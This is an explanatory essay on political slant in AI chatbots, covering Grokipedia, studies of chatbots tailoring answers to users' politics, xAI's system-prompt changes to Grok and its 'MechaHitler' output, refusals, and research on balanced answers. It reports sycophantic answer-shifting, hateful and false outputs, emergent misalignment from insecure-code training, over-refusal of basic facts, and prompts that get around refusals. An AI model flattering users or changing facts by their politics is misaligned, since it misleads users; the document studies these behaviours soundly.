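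Conservapedia was an earlier attempt of this kind. Andrew Schlafly, a conservative lawyer, founded the online encyclopedia in 2006 because he thought Wikipedia was biased against Christians and conservatives. Its articles reject evolution and dispute Einstein's theory of relativity. Volunteers had to write every page, and few people wanted to. Conservapedia has tens of thousands of articles, while the English Wikipedia has about seven million.

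Musk's company xAI removed that obstacle by having its model write Grokipedia, which opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared its biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians with Wikipedia's. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half the Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it.

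Koch and Posztos found that the politicians' ideology, rather than favouritism towards Republicans, accounts for the difference. They used voting records to rank 1,022 members of Congress from left to right. In both encyclopedias, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the article's author seemed, and this relationship was about twice as strong in Grokipedia. An article might sound this way because it repeats more of its subject's own language, which would still mislead readers, but in a direction that depends on the politician. Republicans in races where Musk's political fund spent money got no extra help.

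Grokipedia's influence may depend less on human readers than Conservapedia's did, because AI systems also use such works. Hausfather, in the Skeptical Science essay, says Grokipedia is meant to replace Wikipedia in training some future models. If developers used it this way, its slant could reach people who never chose a partisan source.

All these products come from the right. Liberals may feel less need for their own chatbot because the mainstream ones already seem close to their views. When He and colleagues' laboratory experiment offered people a choice between two openly partisan bots, liberals preferred their own side's bot even more strongly than conservatives did.

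### The argument for convergence

Several writers expect chatbots to bring people's beliefs closer together. The philosopher Dan Williams argued in a March 2026 essay that social media shifted power from experts to the public, and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that he compares the models to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago. The bureaus were to gather facts scientifically and explain them to citizens, and companies have now built something similar for profit.

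In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews divides technologies into those that push people's views apart and those that bring them together. The printing press pushed views apart, because readers could compare texts and see where they disagreed. American network television brought views together, because in the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinnertime were tuned to one of three news broadcasts, which all relied on similar official sources.

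Matthews thinks chatbots resemble the television networks because developers train the chatbots on much the same text. His example is the killing of Renee Good, whom an immigration officer shot in her car in Minneapolis in January 2026. Conservatives on X asked Grok whether a video showed her trying to run the officer over, and Grok answered that she wasn't trying to. Matthews reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

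Hausfather sees the same tendency in science. A Google search lets people pick a page they agree with from a list, while a chatbot gives one answer that usually reflects expert opinion. He also describes a worse outcome, in which "models themselves fragment" and people look for ones that reinforce their views. He guesses that most people will use accurate models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, while "second-tier models" will lead motivated users to less factual information.

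The evidence mostly supports Hausfather's forecast. Large numbers of people in both parties use ChatGPT, and openly partisan products have small audiences. Andrew Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed not to want a chatbot that kept them in an echo chamber. Models also seem to lose only a little approval when they give balanced answers.

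Models don't always agree. In Renault and colleagues' study, Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on only about half the posts, many of which concerned current events. When someone asks about vaccines, models can draw on decades of research, but they may find only a few conflicting reports about something that happened that morning. Models are therefore most likely to agree on questions that experts have already settled.

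The value of agreement also depends on the view people share. Matthews points out that CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation. The networks shared a narrow view, and few viewers heard any other.

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a careful reader of two sources that lean in opposite directions can use each to fill the other's gaps. If both lean the same way, comparing them only brings the reader as close to the facts as the less slanted one. Most leading chatbots seem to lean left on questions of value, so someone who consults three of them about taxes may still miss good conservative arguments. A competent right-leaning model would be useful to that person, but a model that rejected the evidence on vaccines would only add errors.

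### One chatbot, different answers

The most serious objection to the convergence argument is that people who use the same chatbot may not get the same answers. *AI Pandering* tested ChatGPT in conversations with invented users who held different political views. ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's original view in 60–90% of conversations. It also recommended different news sources to left-wing and right-wing users, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views and appeared early in the conversation.

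*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* reports a similar test that used ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, which carry information about a user between chats. The researchers first entered statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the politics it inferred. When it had no information about the user, its answers were most like those it gave to people with left-leaning opinions.

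In the Global Witness investigation, too, both ChatGPT and Grok gave inconsistent answers when the supposed user changed. Grok went much further, calling people who attend UN climate conferences "globalist parasites", according to The Nerve.

Studies with invented users probably overstate the problem, because researchers make those users state their politics clearly, while a real person may just ask whether a story is true. Matthews expects most people to give a chatbot little context and so get much the same answer as everyone else, though he says sycophancy makes him less confident. As chatbots store more information about their users, fewer questions will come without any context.

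Some adjustment is also harmless. A chatbot can reasonably describe a carbon tax to a conservative in terms of markets and to a liberal in terms of future generations, as long as both learn the same facts about its cost. The finding about confidence in *AI Pandering* is more worrying because the evidence for a fact doesn't depend on who is asking.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) is more sceptical of all these predictions. It predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, because most people follow little political news and rarely change their opinions for long. If this is right, chatbots will neither reunite the public nor divide it much further. The experiments in which people accepted corrections don't contradict this, since the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it.

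For now, people of both parties mostly use the same few chatbots, so if one chatbot gave users different answers depending on their politics, it could affect far more people than Arya or Truth Social's search tool. The differences would also be harder to notice. Anyone can buy a rival newspaper and compare the headlines, but someone whose chatbot has adapted to them sees only the answers it gives them. To compare, they would have to ask a friend with different politics to try the same question.

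## How developers change answers under pressure

A developer who wants a chatbot to answer differently can rewrite its standing instructions, change the sources it reads, retrain it, or have it decline to answer. Each method can also change answers the developer didn't mean to change.

Developers can change a model's answers most easily by editing the system prompt, and the edit takes effect at once. But a line written to fix one embarrassing answer is also there when users ask about unrelated subjects, such as football or tax returns, and the model may respond to it in ways the developer didn't intend.

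Changing a chatbot's sources mainly affects answers that it has to look up. If a developer excludes newspapers because their opinion pages lean left, the chatbot also loses their reporting on floods and court cases. The remaining sources, such as posts on X, then have more influence.

Post-training changes the model itself. Timoneda (2026) notes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that about a thousand questions paired with good answers can be enough to teach a model to follow instructions in general. When people then rank the model's answers, whoever writes the ranking rules has to decide which political questions have a right answer.

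Developers can give a model a political lean with little data or computing power. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado trained a "RightWingGPT" on material including *National Review* articles and excerpts from conservative writers. Its answers moved right on four political tests, and those of a "LeftWingGPT" moved left.

Post-training can have odd side effects because models generalise from their training examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and it then sometimes expressed admiration for Nazi leaders in conversations unrelated to code. Rewarding answers that people like can also teach a model to flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering, and the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users.

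A developer can make a chatbot decline certain questions by training it to refuse them or by adding a filter that blocks them before the model sees them. Refusing avoids misstating facts but can withhold them, and some users may get refusals where others get answers. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English.

### Grok in 2025

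In February 2025, users found that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. After Grok's posts about "white genocide" in May, xAI began publishing its system prompts.

The New York Times later reconstructed how Grok's answers had changed by putting 41 political questions to it through xAI's developer interface, each time adding the instructions from a particular date. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises the results. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the instructions of 16 May said it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics".

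In June, Grok told a user on X that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, a claim several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Under its 6 July instructions, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

Musk announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". The company now instructed it to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok soon told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

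By 8 July Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to Michigan Public, Grok claimed in another thread to identify a woman from a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X and apologised. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI said an update had mistakenly restored old instructions and that these had been live for 16 hours.

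The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced xAI's list of the instructions that the company said had led Grok to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. xAI had told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human".

xAI removed the lines but kept pursuing Musk's aims. The Decoder reports that the replacement instructions had Grok trust its own "knowledge and values" and always assume that the media were biased. That same week Musk promised his overnight fix to Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilization. On 15 July xAI again gave Grok explicit permission to be politically incorrect.

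The 11 July instructions moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, but moved about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. A version of Grok for businesses, without these editorial instructions, answered the same questions about as neutrally as ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that the system prompt caused much of the slant. But the test may not reproduce exactly what users saw, because Grok's replies on X also depended on the surrounding posts.

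Grok's choice of sources also changed that July, apparently unintentionally. When the news agency AFP asked the new Grok 4 whether people should colonise Mars, the model first looked up Musk's latest posts on the subject, SpaceDaily reports. The system prompt didn't mention Musk's opinions, and Grok didn't look them up when asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder. xAI explained that when users asked what Grok thought, the model looked for the views of the company or its owner. Willison found that xAI's fix included a new line requiring answers to come from "independent analysis".

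### Why a short instruction affects unrelated topics

A model learns from many kinds of writers, and an instruction makes some kinds of writing more likely than others. Hausfather points out in the Skeptical Science essay that text its writers describe as politically incorrect is often racist, antisemitic or sexist.

Suppose a model learned from 1,000 writers, 10 of them bigots. Five of the bigots and 10 of the other writers call themselves politically incorrect. Bigots are 1% of all the writers but a third of those who use the phrase. A model instructed to be politically incorrect may therefore write more like a bigot on every subject, even if the developer was thinking only of crime statistics. Telling the model to make well-substantiated claims helps less than it seems to, because bigots also say that the evidence is on their side.

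xAI's explanation adds another cause, which is that Grok copied the tone of hostile threads. The two explanations are compatible, but xAI ran the tests that identified the faulty lines, and outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) shows how political associations can affect apparently unrelated answers. Tam fed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress into Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and recorded the numbers it computed internally. Given one tweet from each party, a weighted combination of the numbers from one stage of processing would identify the Republican tweet about 94% of the time.

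Tam then increased or decreased this combination while the model was writing. When pushed to the right, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a nightmare for taxpayers", and when pushed to the left, it praised the policy. Its advice on where to live also changed, with Austin and Portland recommended when it was pushed left and Oklahoma City and Omaha when it was pushed right. Its recommendations for cars and home energy showed no clear political shift.

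The model also attributed apparently invented quotations to real politicians. Removing the partisan combination didn't reliably make answers neutral, since the model then called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". Tam studied one small model and changed its internal numbers directly, so the experiment doesn't show that a written instruction works the same way. It does suggest that a developer can't count on changing one political answer without affecting others.

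### Grok in late 2026

On 21 October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in the midterms. The researchers asked about each of 479 races three times, using the developer interfaces with web search on, and told the models to name one candidate. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the counts.

| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
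|---|---|---|
| Recommended the Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Recommended the Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Refused | 375 | 313 |

Grok's sources may explain much of its result. Its searches returned a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of answers and the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action for 23%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, as Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The researchers also noticed instructions they hadn't written in some Grok requests.

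The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok refused the same question. According to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, OpenAI objected that the test therefore didn't reflect what ChatGPT users see. Parikh replied that simple prompts got around the refusals and produced largely similar recommendations. So a refusal can hide a political lean without removing it. GPT's near-uniform preference for Democrats is no easier to call neutral than Grok's preference for Republicans, though neither is a factual error.

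### What the other companies changed

OpenAI's changes have mostly concerned values. In February 2025 it revised the Model Spec to stress intellectual freedom, and gave an example in which ChatGPT affirms both "Black lives matter" and "all lives matter" and explains the history of the slogans. The company denied that it was trying to please the new administration. The December 2025 version has sections headed "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits".

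Anthropic's training and system prompt for even-handedness also mostly concern values. They could affect factual answers if Claude treated a partisan dispute over evidence as a difference of opinion. Timoneda's audit found no sign of this on climate change, where Claude stated the scientific consensus even to strong sceptics.

Google relied more on refusal. Before the 2024 elections, it stopped its chatbot from answering many election questions to avoid spreading errors. The restriction also withheld basic facts. In March 2025, TechCrunch found that Gemini sometimes wouldn't answer when asked who the US president was. Voters still ask chatbots about elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who used Claude for help with dozens of local contests.

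The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Meta apologised, and in August it settled the case and agreed that Starbuck would advise it on political bias. He was entitled to a correction, but one false accusation doesn't establish a political bias, as was also true of Senator Blackburn's complaint about Gemma. In a joint statement, Meta and Starbuck said that the company had made progress on both accuracy and bias, but they didn't list the answers it had changed. A company that wanted outside advice on political balance could appoint critics with different political views and publish their recommendations.

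### Answers that depend on who is asking

A chatbot can also avoid displeasing people by giving different people different answers. In 2026, Timoneda tested six systems in 7,500 conversations. Scripted users revealed their views on a topic through small talk, asked a direct question about it, and pressed twice for an answer. On abortion, answers could range from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). On climate change, 10 meant agreement with the scientific consensus.

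| System | Abortion questions it declined | Average abortion answers, lowest to highest user group | Climate answer to strong sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 | 10.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Few answers | 9.8 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | No answers | 9.5 |

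Most of these systems adjusted their opinions on abortion to the user but kept to the evidence on climate change. Grok, the exception, scored 9.6 on climate when the user had revealed nothing, but about a quarter of its answers to sceptics described the warming as mostly natural and the threat as exaggerated. Gemma almost never contradicted the evidence, but it took no position in nearly half its answers to sceptics.

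Claude also treated users unequally by taking a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Some of the positions it gave conservative users agreed with theirs and some didn't. A user who gets a refusal can't know that someone else got an answer.

Timoneda also had February conversations with Grok 3 that used the same script. When Grok 3 took a position on abortion, it gave liberals strongly liberal answers and conservatives strongly conservative ones. By July, Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives but not liberals. If refusals count as neutral, the average moved only from 5.1 to 4.7, so a test that reported a single score would have missed most of the change.

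GPT-5.5 and Claude graded the answers and were also among the systems tested. The main results held when Timoneda checked them using each grader alone. Systems that usually refused gave few opinions, so their averages are less certain than GPT's.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas to separate the effect of a user's stated opinion from that of a label, such as a description of a conservative voter group. Some models responded more to opinions and others more to labels, and the combined effect was usually smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Giving a model a political persona in the system prompt changed its overall stance but did little to stop it from adjusting to the user. A developer who only rewrites the prompt may therefore change the model's stance without making it much less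 sycophantic.

### Which side do models accommodate?

Törnberg and Schimmel found that models accommodate conservatives far more than progressives. They asked six models 500 questions that divide the parties, either alone or after "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" or the same line for a progressive Democrat. When the user stated no affiliation, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be conservative and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be progressive. On the researchers' main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

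One explanation Törnberg and Schimmel offer is that a model that starts on the left has less room to move left. They also found that models seem to treat the questioner as liberal by default. When asked which answer an unidentified person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. They rebuilt 5,376 debates from the website Debate.org as conversations with four open models. By the end, the models accepted the arguments of 39% of left-wing users and 15.5% of right-wing ones. In a controlled version, invented users with different politics defended the same positions. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it enlarges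 the state. Left-wing users still had a 13.6-point advantage.

Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far a model's answers move, while Elbouanani and colleagues measured how often the model ends up endorsing the user's argument. Timoneda's results for GPT on abortion show how both findings can be true. GPT's answer was 6.8 when it had no information about the user, 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives. The answer moved slightly further for the conservatives, but only the liberals got one close to their own view.

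That doesn't explain everything, because the left-wing advantage in the debate study persisted when the position was the same. The models may be more responsive to left-wing reasoning, or the generated right-wing arguments may have been weaker, although human reviewers checked that the two sides were comparable in quality. The studies also used different models, and models may respond differently to a user who states a party affiliation than to one who argues a case.

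The advantage also depends on training. Elbouanani and colleagues trained copies of a small Alibaba model on matching articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia. Left-wing users had a 13.1-point advantage with the Wikipedia version, while right-wing users had a 1.2-point advantage with the Grokipedia version. In a larger model, training on Grokipedia reduced the left's advantage from 8.6 points to almost nothing. This shows that changing the training text can alter whose arguments a model accepts, although the study didn't test Grok itself.

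### Fewer complaints, different facts

A company under pressure has a reason to tailor answers to users' politics, because people rarely complain when a chatbot agrees with them. Suppose 1,000 conservatives and 1,000 liberals ask whether immigrants commit more crime than citizens. If one accurate answer draws 200 complaints, versions that hint at what each group expects might draw only 20, but some users would have learned something false. If the company then trained the model on users' ratings, it would reinforce the same behaviour.

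This may do limited harm on questions of values. But people who have received different accounts of what is warming the planet can't usefully argue about a carbon tax. Timoneda's evidence suggests that most leading systems haven't reached that point on climate, but that Grok has gone some way towards it.

### Telling a correction from a softened fact

The wording of a new instruction doesn't show whether it corrects a political bias or weakens a factual answer. Telling a chatbot to assume media bias sounds like a correction, but xAI's new instructions replaced a supported answer about political violence with a contrary one. When the chatbot's answer about the greatest threat to civilization changed from disinformation to low fertility, one debatable opinion replaced another.

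To check a change fairly, a tester would ask the model two sets of questions before and after it, one about values and one about facts. On values questions, such as whether the death penalty is right, the new answers should include good arguments that the old ones left out. On factual questions, they should be at least as accurate as before, whichever side the facts embarrass. The tester should repeat the questions as a conservative, as a liberal and as someone who doesn't reveal their politics. If the change makes answers about the death penalty more balanced but answers about vaccines vaguer, the developer should keep only the improvement.

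For outsiders to make this check, a public record of changes would need to contain:

- the full system prompt with dates, including any instructions added elsewhere in the product
- the sources that the chatbot favours or excludes
- the rules for ranking political answers in post-training, and any material chosen for its politics
- the subjects it declines to discuss, in each language
- the reason for each change and who asked for it, including owners, officials and outside advisers
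- answers to a fixed set of questions before and after, for users with different politics

xAI's published prompts were more than many companies offered in 2025, but publishing the intended prompt isn't enough if an update can revive old instructions. Developers can reasonably withhold details that would help people get around safety filters. They could still let independent testers see those details and use old versions of their models. Timoneda could compare the two Groks only because the earlier conversations had been saved, since Grok 3 is no longer available.

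Outsiders can also keep their own records. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) tracked how 12 models answered more than 12,000 questions, asked almost daily from July to November 2024. Such a record can show that an answer changed overnight, but only the company can explain why.

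## Which ways of giving unwelcome answers keep trust

Developers can also change how a chatbot presents facts without changing the facts, or let outsiders check its answers. Recent research supports a fairly clear recommendation for questions of value. For questions of fact, developers mostly have to borrow from science communication, where researchers have usually measured what people believe after reading a message, not whether they still trust its source.

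### Balance on questions of value

In May 2026 Jonathan Stray and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, which defines a neutral answer by how people on opposite sides of an issue rate it. First discard any answer if another one pleases one side more and the other side at least as much. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier, where an answer can't gain approval on one side without losing some on the other. The neutral answer is then

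the answer on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval, from 0 to 1. Suppose a chatbot could give four answers to a question about gun control.

| Answer | Approval, side 1 | Approval, side 2 | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | On the frontier |
| B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 | Chosen |
| C | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.28 | On the frontier |
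| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | Discarded, because both sides prefer B |

Someone who looked only for the smallest gap between the two sides would pick D, though both sides like it less than B. A refusal to answer could easily end up like D, by annoying both sides equally.

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, deportation and carbon taxes. They sorted people by their position on each issue rather than by party, because opinions on some issues, such as the death penalty and labour unions, follow the liberal–conservative divide only loosely. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit, some neutral and some angry, and collected eight answers to each question. Five were the ordinary answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced one, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended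 by saying that reasonable people disagree.

Each of the 7,434 participants read four answers without knowing which model had written them. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "This AI response is fair", giving 208,152 ratings in total. The table shows average agreement with "I approve of this AI response", where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
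|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answers kept the average gap between the sides below 5% and best met the definition of neutrality on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, people's approval of these answers was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side, and ratings of fairness fell by 2% at most. A company worried about losing partisan customers therefore has less reason to fear giving balanced answers than it might think.

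Among the ordinary answers, only Grok's didn't lean liberal, but like D in the example, they reached the frontier on only one issue in 20. They were also balanced only on average, since liberals liked them more on abortion and conservatives liked them more on deportation.

Balanced answers lose more approval when people think the other side has no case at all. Moving from a one-sided to a balanced answer cut conservatives' approval by 26% on abortion, and liberals' approval by 14% on shifting money from the police to social services. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Only an answer that left out the other side would satisfy that person.

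The participants read answers to someone else's question in a paid survey, so the results don't show whether they would keep using a balanced chatbot for months. Each answer had only about 19 readers on average, which is enough to compare models across an issue but not to judge a single disputed answer.

### Why the same rule can fail on facts

Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions like "do you favor carbon taxes?" over "is climate change occurring?" The choice matters because the rule can select a false answer to a factual question. Suppose people on two sides rate two answers about whether vaccines cause autism. A plain "no", with the evidence, gets 0.85 from one side and 0.45 from the other. An answer that calls the evidence mixed gets 0.60 and 0.58. Neither answer scores higher with both sides, so both are on the frontier, and the rule selects the false one because its two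 scores are closer together.

Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would make answers more accurate, but they leave this for future research. It could work where enough people on both sides know the evidence, but it seems less likely to work on a belief tied to identity, where most of one side may prefer the misleading version. They also suggest choosing which positions to include by how many people hold them. That suits a moral question like abortion, but on a factual question it would include any mistake that enough people believe.

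That kind of balance could be tempting, as a small Dutch project shows. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes Infobot, a chatbot built by Shreya Dubey and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam. It offered people four climate headlines that reflected mainstream science and four that opposed climate action or called climate change a hoax. In experiments with 177 and 58 people, those with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted Infobot more than other participants did. In the larger experiment, they also spent less time reading the mainstream summaries than the alternative ones.

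Everyone used the same chatbot, so the experiments can't show that balance earned the trust. That would take a comparison with a chatbot that gave only the scientific account. If balance was the reason, Infobot earned trust by treating a hoax theory as the equal of climate science. Koehler's experiment with economists' opinions suggests that such pairings can mislead even people with no stake in the matter. Dubey told Dolan that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could "end up legitimising misinformation".

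### Stating what experts agree on

A chatbot can report how many experts accept a finding, which is often useful because people underestimate scientific agreement. Between 97% and 99.9% of the peer-reviewed climate literature accepts human-caused warming, but in a recent survey people in the United Kingdom estimated the agreement at 65% on average.

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree. This raised people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, so a typical reader of the message gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the people who hadn't read it. The message changed people's own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which puts a typical reader above about 52% to 54% of those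 who hadn't read it. It had no direct effect on support for public action.

The consensus message worked better on people who leaned right or had less trust in climate scientists, probably because their estimates of the consensus had further to rise. This is encouraging, given Kahan's finding that people tend to recognise someone as an expert when that person agrees with them. People may doubt a particular scientist but still learn from a count of how many scientists agree. However, the participants were volunteers recruited online, and about two-thirds had a university degree.

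Većkalov and colleagues also tried a longer message, which added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, but it worked no better. A chatbot therefore seems to be no less persuasive if it leaves "crisis" out of a factual answer. Like "urgent", the word is partly a value judgement.

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten best-known approaches on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with similar effects in both parties. None increased donations to environmental causes. The researchers had earlier tried to replicate three highly cited approaches in five smaller studies and found little evidence that they worked. According to ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy*, the most successful message combined the scientific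 consensus with a warning about fake debates that make the science look unsettled.

These effects are much smaller than the fall of about 11 points when an AI discussed people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. The comparison is rough because the topics and scales differ, but it suggests that a chatbot may gain more by answering a sceptic's follow-up questions than by perfecting its first sentence. A chatbot also has an advantage over a leaflet, because a person who has just asked a question is already paying attention. *Not Getting the Message on Climate?* (Carnes and Henderson, 2025) identifies attention as a major obstacle when campaigners send the public messages that worked in surveys.

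### Messengers from the audience's own side

People may accept an unwelcome fact more easily from someone on their own side. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) studied 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those shown a video of Trump endorsing the Covid-19 vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" about getting vaccinated.

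Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, measured actual vaccinations. In October 2021 they spent almost $100,000 on YouTube advertisements in randomly chosen counties, using clips of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News. The advertisements increased vaccinations by an estimated 103 in the average county, or roughly one for every dollar spent. But the estimate is very imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from about 50 fewer to about 250 more vaccinations per county. The effect also seemed larger in counties where Trump had less support, which is odd if the advertisements worked through loyalty to him.

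Matthew Goldberg and colleagues ran a similar campaign on climate change for a month in two competitive congressional districts, using videos of speakers chosen for their likely appeal to conservatives. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* reports that Republicans' acceptance of human-caused warming rose by several percentage points.

A messenger who persuades one group can put off others. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments on Covid-19 with 85,191 Americans. In October 2020, telling people that Trump endorsed a vaccine made strong Republicans more willing to take it and Democrats less willing, and lowered average willingness by 9 points. An endorsement from the government scientist Anthony Fauci raised willingness by 5.5 points in both parties. By April 2021, endorsements from Joe Biden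 and Barack Obama lowered willingness by about 10 points among people still unvaccinated, including Democrats.

Information that didn't mention a politician either moved both parties by similar amounts or moved neither. Facts about boosters and the coming winter surge raised people's willingness to get a booster by more than 8 points. In June 2021, just telling people that the CDC recommended a particular mask policy raised support for it by 6 points, again about equally in both parties. A chatbot that cites an agency does much the same thing. But that experiment predates Kennedy's replacement of the CDC's vaccine advisers, and people may now disagree more about which health authority a chatbot should cite.

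Changing whom people trust in general is harder than changing one opinion. In *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, a 2025 study of 7,800 Americans, the psychologist Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues tried five ways to raise conservatives' trust in scientists, and none worked. The five included presenting conservative scientists and showing how results fitted conservative beliefs, according to CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests*.

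A chatbot can quote a conservative scientist to conservative users. This is honest if the quotation is representative and every user gets the same facts. But the chatbot would have to guess each user's politics, and a wrong guess could backfire, as Trump's endorsement did among Democrats. Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025), in *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, found that a source's party mattered far more than the wording of its message when 2,123 voters judged proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. For a chatbot that people in both parties use, citing figures and agencies is therefore a safer default than citing politicians.

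### Affirming values and leaving out the policy

Psychologists have also tried to make people less defensive before they hear an unwelcome fact. In self-affirmation, people first recall a value that matters to them, such as family or honesty, so that the fact feels less like an attack on who they are. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a December 2025 review, reports small benefits for health behaviour. It also cites evidence that people who do the exercise accept corrections more readily, even when the false belief is tied to their identity. But a chatbot that opened every correction by praising the user's values might seem to be flattering them, which sycophantic models already do too much.

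Another approach is to connect the message with values the audience holds, for example by describing pollution to conservatives as a stain on the purity of the land. The evidence is mixed. In the study by Voelkel and colleagues, purity was among the more successful messages but didn't increase donations. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) describes a comparison of 17 messages in which a similar appeal did move Republicans to support climate action financially. But other researchers found that wording environmental messages around loyalty, authority and purity left the political divide as wide as before.

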